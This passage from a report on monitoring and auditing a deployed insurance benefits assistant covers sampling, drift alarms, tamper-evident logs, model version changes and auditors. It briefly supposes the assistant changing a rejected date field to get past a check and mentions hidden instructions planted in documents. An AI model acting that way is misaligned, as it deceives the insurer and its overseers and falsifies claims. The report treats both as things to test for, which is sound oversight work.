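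Drug regulators are stricter than IMDA, which would have people review selected steps. The FDA told Purolea to review every output. The EU's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing go further and would keep generative models out of critical uses, though Saram reports that regulators held a workshop in June 2026 to reconsider the limits. Stricter review is reasonable for a master production record because it affects every batch a factory makes and a company writes few of them. If an insurer applied the FDA's rule to 6,000 payments, its reviewers would develop the approval fatigue described above.

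Approval fatigue can also have legal consequences in the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which could include refusing a claim. Europe's data protection authorities have long held that the rule still applies when the human check is only a token one. If staff approve the assistant's refusals without reading them, the insurer may be making solely automated decisions without realising it. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* notes that regulators in France, Britain and Spain have also published guidance or commentary on agents.

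All of these documents address the organisation that uses an agent. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code that instead covers the behaviour of its own models and is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, so it could not change a date to get past a rejection.

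Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well it works. Even a finished code would not be evidence that a model follows it. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, a separate document for customers, already requires them to take their own technical and operational measures, including for applications that act autonomously.

The insurer can test for this behaviour whichever model it uses. It could give a test copy of the assistant 300 claims that the system rightly rejects because of the date, and count how often the assistant changes the date. If it never does, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. With 100 such rejections a month, that would be one false date a month, so the insurer should keep the rule about rejected fields even after a perfect result.

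## What should be monitored and logged after release?

The insurer also has to keep measuring the assistant's performance once members rely on it. Staff can estimate how often the assistant fails by reading a sample of real conversations. They need a log to find out why a particular reply went wrong.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues based their March 2026 report for NIST, AI 800-4, on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories and its problems into gaps (subjects that get too little attention), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions.

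Many attendees did not know what to measure and had no agreed standards to follow. Live answers have to be checked against correct ones, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. Each component of a system may keep its own log, and nobody combines the logs. Companies also have reasons to release quickly and little incentive to pay for monitoring that customers haven't asked for. One attendee was unsure what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

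Rao and colleagues prescribe no methods and say their main contribution is documenting these problems. This is reasonable because there were few validated methods and the right measure depends on the use. For example, a count of wrong denials would be useless for a coding tool. But practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance, and NIST's *New Report*, a web summary, invites comments while the agency considers how best to support practitioners.

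NIST did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The literature review stopped in June 2025. The report is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult at that time, but much weaker evidence of how common each difficulty is or whether newer tools have resolved any of them.

### A plan for the benefits assistant

The insurer can use the six categories as headings for its plan. NIST's open questions include who should monitor, how often, and what should prompt a new evaluation, so the insurer has to decide these itself.

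| Category | What the insurer measures | Who and how often | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Wrong denials, estimated from a sample | Claims staff, monthly | An estimate above 20 a month, or several on one plan |
| Operational | Replies with no filter decision or log entry | Engineers, continuously | Any such reply |
| Human factors | What members understood from a reply | Call centre, 50 phone calls a month | More than two members misread a correct answer |
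| Security | Hidden instructions in documents; requests for other members' records | Security team, daily and for each new document | One successful attack |
| Compliance | Whether members saw the AI notice; whether deletion happened on time | Privacy officer, 100 conversations a month | Any failure |
| Large-scale impacts | Use of covered treatment, by plan, language and age | Actuaries, twice a year | An unexplained fall in one group |

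Each trigger needs an action and someone with the authority to take it. For example, if the estimate of wrong denials goes above 20, the head of claims could send every denial to staff for review until they find the cause. If the assistant denies cover in 10,000 conversations a month, reviewing them at one minute each would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job.

The human factors row is easy to leave out. Human factors made up a larger share of the comments at NIST's workshops than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. The insurer's assistant could be accurate and still mislead people. A member who reads "covered once you have met your deductible" may think it means "not covered", and the insurer would find that out only by talking to her.

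The last row is the hardest to interpret. If members who use the assistant claim less physiotherapy than those who don't, the cause could be wrong denials or differences in age or health between the two groups. The insurer can therefore use the comparison mainly to decide where to investigate.

### How many conversations should staff read?

In a random sample, every conversation is equally likely to be selected. As in the pre-launch tests, the chance that a sample of n conversations contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. The table shows this chance for a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and for the insurer's limit of 0.01 per cent.

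| Conversations read | Chance of at least one failure at 0.1 per cent | At 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 3,000 | 95 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 30,000 | Almost 100 per cent | 95 per cent |

Reviewing 3,000 conversations at one minute each takes 50 hours, which is enough to detect a rate ten times the limit. Detecting a rate at the limit takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time staff.

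These are the chances that the sample contains a failure, but staff also have to notice it. If 0.1 per cent of conversations contain a wrong denial and staff recognise four in five of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 1,000 falls from 63 to 55 per cent. Staff therefore need the policy open beside the conversation.

### Why targeted samples can mislead

Staff will find more failures per hour if they use targeted sampling, which means looking where failures are likely. They could read denials that scored just below the filter's threshold, denials on the old plan with the badly scanned documents, and conversations in which a member asked the same question twice.

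Suppose staff read the 500 most suspicious denials and find ten wrong ones. The insurer then knows only that at least ten of the month's 200,000 conversations contained a wrong denial. The other 199,500 might contain none or 200. The insurer can't apply the 2 per cent error rate to all 200,000 conversations, which would give 4,000 wrong denials, because staff read only the most suspicious cases. The count is also a poor guide to change over time, because it rises when someone improves the search for suspicious denials, even if the assistant behaves as before.

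The insurer can get both benefits by dividing the conversations into groups and sampling at random within each. If staff read one in six conversations in a group, each failure they find represents about six failures in that group.

| Group | Conversations a month | Read | Wrong denials found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious denials | 500 | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Other denials | 9,500 | 1,500 | 1 | About 6 |
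| Everything else | 190,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 16 wrong denials a month among 3,000 conversations. If staff had reviewed the same number of conversations but picked them at random from the whole month, they would have had only about a one in five chance of seeing any wrong denials.

The estimate is still rough, because one find in 1,500 is compatible with anything from almost none to about 35 in the second group. The total for the two groups of denials could plausibly be between 10 and 45. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors should treat a required property as a constraint and keep estimating the risk that the system is violating it. By that standard, the insurer cannot yet conclude that it is within its limit. Its best estimate of 16 is below the limit, but there is a substantial chance that the true number is above it, so the insurer should pool several months of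 results before deciding.

Finding no failures in a sample of 1,000 conversations from the third group would be consistent with as many as 570 failures among all 190,000. The insurer is relying on its software to put every denial in the first two groups. Staff should test the software with denials in many wordings, because no affordable sample of the third group would show that the software had missed some denials.

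### Complaints and claims

Complaints cost little to collect, but few people make them. Attendees at NIST's workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A member who believes a wrong denial is correct has no reason to complain. If one in 50 members who received a wrong denial complained, 20 wrong denials a month would produce one complaint every two and a half months. A tenfold rise in wrong denials would produce four complaints a month, which a busy call centre could easily overlook.

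The insurer should therefore investigate each complaint but never use complaints to estimate how often problems occur. When a complaint is justified, staff can search for other conversations in which the assistant used the same clause.

Paid claims can also reveal wrong denials. Some members file a claim despite being told that the plan doesn't cover the treatment, and the insurer pays it. If one in ten wrongly denied members did so, matching paid claims with earlier denials would uncover two of the 20 wrong denials a month. These members are probably more persistent or better informed than the rest, so this is a targeted sample too. The matching also works only if the record of the conversation still exists when the claim arrives.

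### Alarms for drift

Drift is a change over time in how a system behaves, whether or not its name or version label changes. Reading conversations is a slow way to detect it, so software can also track a simpler measure every day, such as how many conversations contain a denial.

With 10,000 denials a month, a typical day has about 333 among 6,667 conversations. Chance alone moves that count, with a standard deviation of

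√(6,667 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 18

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means below 280 or above 386. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once a year. If the share of denials jumped from 5 to 6 per cent, the alarm would very probably sound within two days.

A rise to 5.3 per cent would take about a month to trigger it. A cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects small changes sooner. Each day, the software subtracts 343 from the count and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 90, which takes about ten days on average after a rise to 5.3 per cent.

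Neither alarm would be much use for detecting a rise in wrong denials. If wrong denials rose from 20 to 200 a month, the assistant would produce six more denials a day, which is well within ordinary variation. The output filter's confirmed catches are a better signal because they normally number about 42 a week, and a doubling to 84 would be more than six standard deviations above normal.

Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. An insurer that tracked 20 independent measures daily with the three-deviation rule would get about 20 false alarms a year. It would also get alarms for real changes with harmless causes, such as enrolment season or a new exclusion in the policy. To narrow down the cause, the insurer can put the same few hundred test questions to the assistant every night. If those answers stay the same while live denials rise, members are probably asking different questions.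 If the test answers change too, the cause is more likely to be the model, the instructions or the documents.

### What a log entry needs

When an alarm or complaint leads an auditor to a particular conversation, the auditor has to work out how the system produced the reply. The log entry below is for the member who asked about physiotherapy after knee surgery.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:41:07 UTC |
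| Request | Third message in the conversation, with a number that every component uses |
| Context | Her question and the earlier messages |
| Model version | The version the insurer requested and the one that replied |
| Instructions | Version 14 of the hidden instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Her plan's policy, version 7, page 31 |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, length limit, available tools |
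| Filter decisions | Filter version 3.2, score 0.41, threshold 0.50, passed |
| Output | The reply before filtering and the reply she saw |
| Human intervention | None |

An auditor can see from this entry that the search returned page 31, which has the exclusion, but not page 32, which has the exception for surgery. The filter then let the reply through with a score below its threshold. The insurer would start by repairing the search. Without the document field, staff might have blamed the model.

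Each log entry must contain the reply itself, because running the request again may produce a different one, or may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model. A version number for the instructions or the policy is enough only if the insurer keeps the old versions. If the assistant can also take actions, the log must record every tool call and its result. If an employee edits or releases a reply, the log must record who did so and what they changed.

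The app, the search software, the provider's service and the filter each write their own logs, and the shared request number links the records that belong to the same request. With 200,000 conversations a month, matching them by time alone would often fail.

### Tamper evidence and retention

A company under investigation has a motive to edit its logs. Hashes make such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later hashes. The company could still do that, so it should send the latest hash to an outside party every day.

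This protects entries after the software has written them. It can't reveal a reply that the software never logged, or an entry that was wrong from the start. To check for those, an auditor can send 40 questions from test accounts, save the replies, and compare them with the log three months later.

The insurer can delete old conversations without breaking the chain if the chain contains only hashes, each calculated from the text and a long random number. Once the insurer has deleted both the text and the number, nobody can use the remaining hash to guess what the member wrote.

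Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. The 90 days set in the insurer's DPIA are too short for a member who discovers a wrong denial after four months, and the AI Act's six-month minimum applies only to high-risk systems. If the insurer kept everything for a year, it would hold 2.4 million conversations at any time. If it kept everything for 90 days and only the denials for the rest of the year, it would hold about 690,000, including nearly all those needed in a later dispute about a wrong denial. It would have to amend the DPIA and tell members.

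### Standards for logging

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, is at or near completion. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to a vote in November 2025, describes a typical log entry as containing a time, source, event type, content and severity level. Organisations must choose which events to log based on risk, and must document their reasons, their retention policy and what the system does when log storage runs out. They must also identify their own requirements for protecting a log's integrity, but the draft mentions checks for tampering only as something that logging can include.

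Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft. A July data sheet from Luxembourg's government, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed the standard as under development. It may have been published since then, because the German standards body DIN lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its undated project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

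Europe is preparing its own logging standard to supplement the international one, ISO/IEC 24970. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from May, refers to the international standard for some of its requirements and adds events specific to the AI Act, such as signs that a system has been substantially modified. Once the EU formally cites such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. That presumption would help the insurer with the version that quotes premiums. Both standards are optional for the original assistant, which is probably not high-risk.

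Both drafts allow for an organisation choosing the wrong events to log at first. In the international draft, ISO/IEC accepts that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and the European draft has a clause on continual reassessment. The insurer could review which fields it logs whenever missing information stalls an investigation.

### The privacy cost

If a log is detailed enough for someone to investigate a wrong denial, it also contains private details such as a member's knee surgery, her son's psychiatrist or her dispute with an employer. The more complete the log is, the more a thief or a curious employee could learn from it. Rao and colleagues list this privacy risk among the barriers that affect every category of monitoring.

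Removing names protects users less than it appears to. The times and details of an AI agent's activities could identify its user even when the agent's identifier does not, according to one paper in their review. Language models have also become good at matching anonymous text to people. The insurer should remove names before staff read samples, but still treat the samples as health data, restrict who can open them and log each access.

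Privacy promises can also stop information from reaching the company that needs it. An insurer's logs could help a model provider diagnose a fault in its model, but they may contain personal data that the insurer cannot legally share without consent.

Some customers go further and buy services that keep no conversations. Often only the AI company promises this, so the insurer can still keep its own log. But suppose an employer buys the benefits assistant for its workforce on condition that neither the insurer nor the AI company stores what employees write. The filter still works, because it checks each reply before the software discards it. The software can also keep running counts of denials and filter decisions, so the drift alarms work too. But staff can't read a sample of conversations, and nobody can reconstruct a reply after a complaint.

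The insurer could partly make up for this with test accounts, which show how the system answers the insurer's own questions. It could also ask for permission to keep a conversation when an employee reports a problem. Or it could save the log entry on the employee's phone and keep only its hash. If she complains, she can hand over the entry, and the insurer can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. None of these measures would find the wrong denials that employees don't question, so the insurer should tell the employer that it can't measure the failure rate for this service.

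### Can summaries replace reading?

Aggregate analysis lets a company learn from conversations without employees reading them. The best-known published method is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The software discards groups with too few users or conversations, a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information, and staff see only the resulting groups and their sizes.

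In Anthropic's test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Real conversations are messier, and an accurate list of topics doesn't show whether the answers were right. Rao and colleagues quote other limits that Clio's developers acknowledge: the method can't definitively establish what a user intended, patterns in one AI system may not hold for another, and chats don't directly reveal AI's effects on society. The developers also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail.

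That trade-off is severe for wrong denials. If the insurer discarded every group with fewer than 50 conversations, 20 wrong denials could never form their own group. They would be hidden in large groups such as "questions about physiotherapy", where nearly all the answers are correct. The insurer could have a model judge each answer before the grouping and publish only the totals, but the totals would include the model's false alarms, which greatly outnumber real failures when failures are this rare.

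Clio also has to process the conversations, even though it reduces how many people see them. If a service deleted each conversation as soon as it ended, Clio would have nothing to group unless the service kept the summaries.

Aggregate analysis could replace most of the reading that the insurer's staff do to learn what members ask about. It could show that questions about hearing aids had doubled since October, or that the test set had no questions about a subject members raise every day. Staff would still need to read the 3,000 conversations to estimate wrong denials, and the insurer would still need the log entry for the member who was told that her physiotherapy was not covered.

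## How long does an audit result stay true?

Suppose an auditor asks the benefits assistant 6,000 questions about covered treatment in January, finds no wrong denials and signs a report. The report describes the answers returned under one model name on those days, with the instructions and documents the insurer was using then. The insurer will want to rely on the report for longer, perhaps a year. Whether the insurer can do so depends largely on the company that supplies the model.

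That company can change the assistant in two ways. It can keep the model but serve it differently, for example by moving it to different chips, adding a safety filter or changing a default setting. It can also redirect requests for the same model name to a successor. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) calls these version drift and product drift. In either case, the insurer's software may keep sending the same name and receiving fluent answers.

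### Changes behind an unchanged name

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and, as Facchini recounts, found large differences in how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the versions compared were openly different. The 2023 study therefore shows how much an update can change, but not that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed version. But a later study, also cited by Facchini, tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managerial decisions and found its answers largely consistent between an early and a late version.

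A model's answers can also get worse when nobody means to change them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that served Claude. On 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. A separate misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A compiler bug, hidden until engineers removed an earlier workaround, sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token.

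The averages understate what some users experienced, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. The misrouted share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 through Google would have needed more than 250,000 requests to expect a single misrouted one.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Persistent complaints led the company to start investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. It has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

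### The same audit after a year

Facchini measured how well an audit result lasts. In a simulated investment task, a model read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name and university changed between trials. The 36 names were chosen to suggest a gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times. Facchini ran the task in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

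The first round covered four models. The table shows what happened to them and how much notice customers received.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened | Notice given | Minimum notice in the company's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Answered differently a year later; shutdown due in January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down in June 2026 | About 3.5 months | None for stable versions |
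| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired in May 2026 | 3 months | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Withdrawn from the access route in May 2026 | Only the removal date is known | 2 to 3 weeks |

The preference for elite graduates persisted in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, including runs of the successor models. In October 2026 Facchini added five pitches from other industries, and the preference held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

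GPT-4.1 offered elite founders €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026, and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. The prompts were exactly the same in both years, so the test itself did not cause the difference. Facchini compared nine effects of this kind together. If nothing had changed, a difference this large in the overall pattern would arise about once in 200 tests (p = 0.005). But none of the nine changes was significant on its own once Facchini allowed for variation between founders' names and for the number of tests. The overall pattern probably changed, but the data do not establish which parts of it. The 2025 records also lack the name of the model that replied, so the cause could be a change in how the model was served or its replacement by another model.

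Five weeks later, GPT-4.1's preference was almost the same, but Claude Fable 5.1's had nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000, although the model's name had not changed. Facchini repeated the test only once per model and so cannot say whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation between runs.

Successor models differed from their predecessors in all four pairs, though in three the measurements were also a year apart. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds. A new model behind the benefits assistant might similarly deny cover less often but leave out more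 conditions, so a repeat audit should measure both.

One invented task cannot show how quickly other audit results go out of date. An investment amount has no correct answer, so it may shift more easily than the reading of a clear insurance clause. Facchini did not check whether people perceive the names as intended, and does not claim that preferring elite graduates is unfair.

### Who controls the expiry date?

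Facchini also examined public documents from the five providers and Together AI. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes. The companies promised notice periods in documentation that they can edit at any time. Anthropic's promise of 60 days, for example, is in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Serving changes are even harder to track. OpenAI warns in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no dates for these changes.

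One person coded these documents with help from a language model. Privately negotiated contracts may be stricter. For example, a large insurer could ask for a fixed notice period.

In Facchini's theory of "evidence anchoring", the lifetime of an audit result depends on where the measured property resides and who controls changes to the model. The preference for elite graduates seems to be common to a whole class of models, probably because their training data is similar. The insurer rents the model, so the provider decides when it changes. When it does change, the bias persists, but the earlier measurement of it is no longer valid. If the insurer ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it would decide when the model changed and could plan each new audit.

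The theory leads to two remedies. An auditor can test a property across many models of the same class, or the accountable organisation can gain more control through notice periods, fixed versions and a record of which model replied. Testing a whole class would help the insurer find clauses that every model tends to misread. It would not show that the assistant still meets a limit of 20 wrong denials a month, because that limit concerns the size of the problem, and the size changed in Facchini's data. The theory needs a separate test, because Facchini developed it after collecting the first two rounds of data and the experiments cover only rented models with a bias common to the class.

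### Undisclosed steering

A provider or hosting company could also deliberately steer a model's answers without telling customers. Camargo describes "probability placement", in which software slightly raises the chance that an assistant names a paying company or describes it favourably. Other companies can still appear, so no single answer looks suspicious. Unlike a hidden instruction, it adds no text to the prompt that someone might later extract. It could apply only to certain users or dates. Servers already adjust token probabilities on a large scale to watermark text, so the technique is practical.

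Camargo presents this as a possibility and offers no evidence that any major provider does it. Unannounced changes to hidden instructions have occurred, however. Chauvin and colleagues note three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

An auditor could ask the benefits assistant to compare clinic A with clinic B, then clinic B with clinic A, and repeat both questions many times on different dates. If the assistant keeps favouring clinic A for no reason in the policy or the facts, it is biased towards that clinic. The auditor cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the bias comes from training, a retrieved brochure or the provider's software.

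### Fixed versions and version records

The simplest precaution is to request a dated version of the model instead of a general name that the provider redirects to different versions over time. Facchini found that four of the six companies offer dated versions. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that they will stay the same, but that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. GPT-4.1's answers changed even though Facchini had requested a dated version.

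The provider can also include in every response the name of the model that answered, and the insurer's log already has a field for this. The name would reveal an announced successor or an accidental switch, provided that the provider reports it truthfully. It would not reveal a change in how the same model is served. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in both of Facchini's runs, although its answers differed.

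Camargo proposes a fuller record, with separate hashes for the weights, hidden instructions, retrieval set-up, steering rules and sampling settings. If one hash changed between the audit and a disputed reply, an auditor would know which component to examine, and the provider would not have to publish that component's contents.

### Statistical alarms

The insurer can look for unannounced changes by sending the same small test repeatedly. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods:

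S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here n is the number of tokens observed, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples. To judge whether S is unusually large, software repeatedly shuffles the samples between the two periods and counts how often the shuffled samples give a value at least as high.

Chauvin and colleagues used S to check 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's own endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply when contacted, and two declined to give details. Hourly checks with S would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions. However, only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned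 log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, which needs only the text of the reply. It relies on finding short prompts to which a model gives two or more different first words at temperature zero, because the top tokens are nearly tied. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the words stops appearing. Over 23 days, the test detected lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One change matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected an old Mistral model's name to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. The test is most sensitive at temperature zero, which some current models do not allow.

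A customer who buys access to a model through a reseller can compare the reseller's model with the original provider's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) describes a test that repeatedly prompts a model to pick from a list of letters, numbers or colours, because different models tend to pick different items. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced. For some models, the test also flags a minor change of settings, and it cannot identify the cause. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

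None of these tests shows whether wrong denials have become more common. A new chip might change the reply to "x" without affecting anything that matters to members. The insurer can use such a test as an inexpensive alarm and rerun its own questions when the alarm goes off. It should also set a strict threshold, because a nightly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

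When the insurer reruns its questions, it should compare each new answer with the previous one. Suppose it repeats 1,000 difficult questions after an alarm, and 25 answers have gone from right to wrong while 10 have gone from wrong to right, a net rise of only 15 errors. If the assistant were no better or worse than before, each of the 35 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. A split at least this uneven would then occur only about 1.7 per cent of the time, so the assistant has probably got worse.

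### Proving which model ran

Secure hardware could provide stronger evidence by signing a statement of which model and code it has loaded. The chips exist, but the main providers do not offer this through their model APIs, and Ansari expects that to take two to three years.

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) defines *verifiable inference* as proving that this committed model produced a given output from a given input. Early systems prove one pass through the network, which yields one token, while newer ones prove a whole generated sequence at once.

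Producing a cryptographic proof of inference still takes far too much computation for a busy chatbot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an early system on a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The system took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. At that speed, one proof for each of the assistant's 200,000 monthly conversations would keep about 30 such machines busy all month. Ansari puts routine use five to ten years away. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a protocol that commits to a computation in about six milliseconds, but its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and its guarantee rests on weaker assumptions.

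Even a perfect proof would show only which model ran. The correct model can still wrongly deny coverage if the insurer's software supplies last year's policy.

### Re-audit by calendar or by trigger?

Many rules and contracts set a fixed interval for audits. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. A fixed interval is easy to enforce, but it isn't tied to when the system changes. In Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability study, endpoints changed about 0.86 times a year on average. If changes came at random at that rate, 58 per cent of systems audited annually would change at least once before the next audit. On average, the audit result would describe an earlier version of the system for about four months of the year. These figures would vary by provider, since the observed rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks. Many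 changes may also be harmless.

Facchini recommends tying new audits to changes in the model and obliging providers to announce those changes. But a change that nobody notices won't trigger an audit, and Facchini reads the EU's AI Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model inside someone else's high-risk system. Auditing by a fixed date catches unnoticed model changes, as well as gradual changes in what members ask, which no provider would announce. The insurer therefore needs change-based triggers as well as a latest date for the next full audit.

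Repeating the full audit after every change would be too expensive, because 20 changes a year at 100 hours of marking each would take 2,000 hours. A short check of 300 questions takes five hours and would very probably reveal a failure rate of 1 per cent or more. The short check cannot show that the assistant still meets its much lower limit, so the insurer should use it only for smaller changes and run the full audit if it finds a problem.

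| Trigger | How the insurer learns of it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The provider announces a retirement, redirect or new version | A named employee reads the provider's notices every week | Full audit of the new model before the switch |
| Responses name a different model without warning | The log raises an alert | Staff review all denials until a full audit is complete |
| The provider changes a filter or default setting, or a statistical alarm sounds | Provider's notices; nightly tests | Short check, and a question to the provider if the cause is unknown |
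| Staff edit the hidden instructions | Change record | Short check; full audit if the edit affects how the assistant describes cover |
| Staff add or rewrite a plan document | Change record | New questions on every changed clause, plus the short check |
| Engineers change the document search or the output filter | Change record | Short check, plus tests of long and badly scanned documents or of the filter's labelled cases |
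| The assistant gains a language, a group of members or a tool | Project approval | New risk assessment and full audit |
| Estimated wrong denials exceed the limit, or one causes serious injury | Monthly sample, complaints | Find and fix the cause, then full audit |
| Twelve months pass since the last full audit | Calendar | Full audit |

Some of these responses need preparation. If the provider gives three months' notice of a shutdown, the insurer has to run the old and new models on the same questions before then. It should also keep the exact wording of the questions, the correct answers and the marking rules, as Facchini did with the prompts. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result comes from a change in the assistant or in the test.

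## Who can audit a deployed model, and what does the result prove?

An employer deciding whether to offer the benefits assistant to its workforce has little reason to take the insurer's word that wrong denials stay within the limit. The insurer can ask its internal auditors for a report, hire an outside firm or apply for a certificate. A regulator may also inspect the assistant, and researchers may test it without the insurer's help.

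### Five kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Cost | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Reports to the board, but works for the insurer | The insurer's logs, staff and systems | Staff time | Usually nothing outside the company |
| Paid external auditor | A separate firm that the insurer chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | A fee for each audit | Whatever the contract allows |
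| Certification body | A separate firm that the insurer pays, usually under an accreditation body's supervision | Documents, interviews and samples of records | A fee, plus yearly follow-up audits | The certificate and its scope, but seldom the findings |
| Regulator | Independent of the insurer | Whatever the law lets it demand | Public money or a levy on the industry | Penalties and warnings, usually without trade secrets |
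| Outside researcher | No tie to the insurer, unless it funds the work | Replies to the researcher's own questions | Small bills for queries, many hours of marking | Almost anything lawful |

Vadlamani and colleagues similarly compare auditors and conclude that none sees the whole system. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss. But when a company rents its model from another company, even its internal team cannot examine the weights. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit of such a system may need access to more than one company.

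He also argues that a product team's check of its own product is better called "evaluation" or "assurance" than "audit". An outside firm has a different conflict of interest, because an insurer that dislikes its findings can hire another firm next year. The employer could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor itself, or by asking which firms audited the assistant before and why the insurer replaced them.

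### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor who can only send questions could discover that the assistant wrongly denies cover for physiotherapy after knee surgery and, with enough questions, estimate how often it does so. But the estimate would be based on the auditor's questions rather than those of real users, and the auditor could not tell from the replies which component was at fault.

The logs can fill both gaps, because they contain members' real questions and the pages the search returned. They also show whether the filter was on throughout the year. Staff can explain what the records leave out, for example that they stopped reading held replies in March because there were too many. This access can expose members' personal data to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access in AI auditing, notes that EU regulators may handle personal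 data only as far as is necessary and proportionate. By the same standard, an auditor who needs 3,000 conversations should not copy all 200,000.

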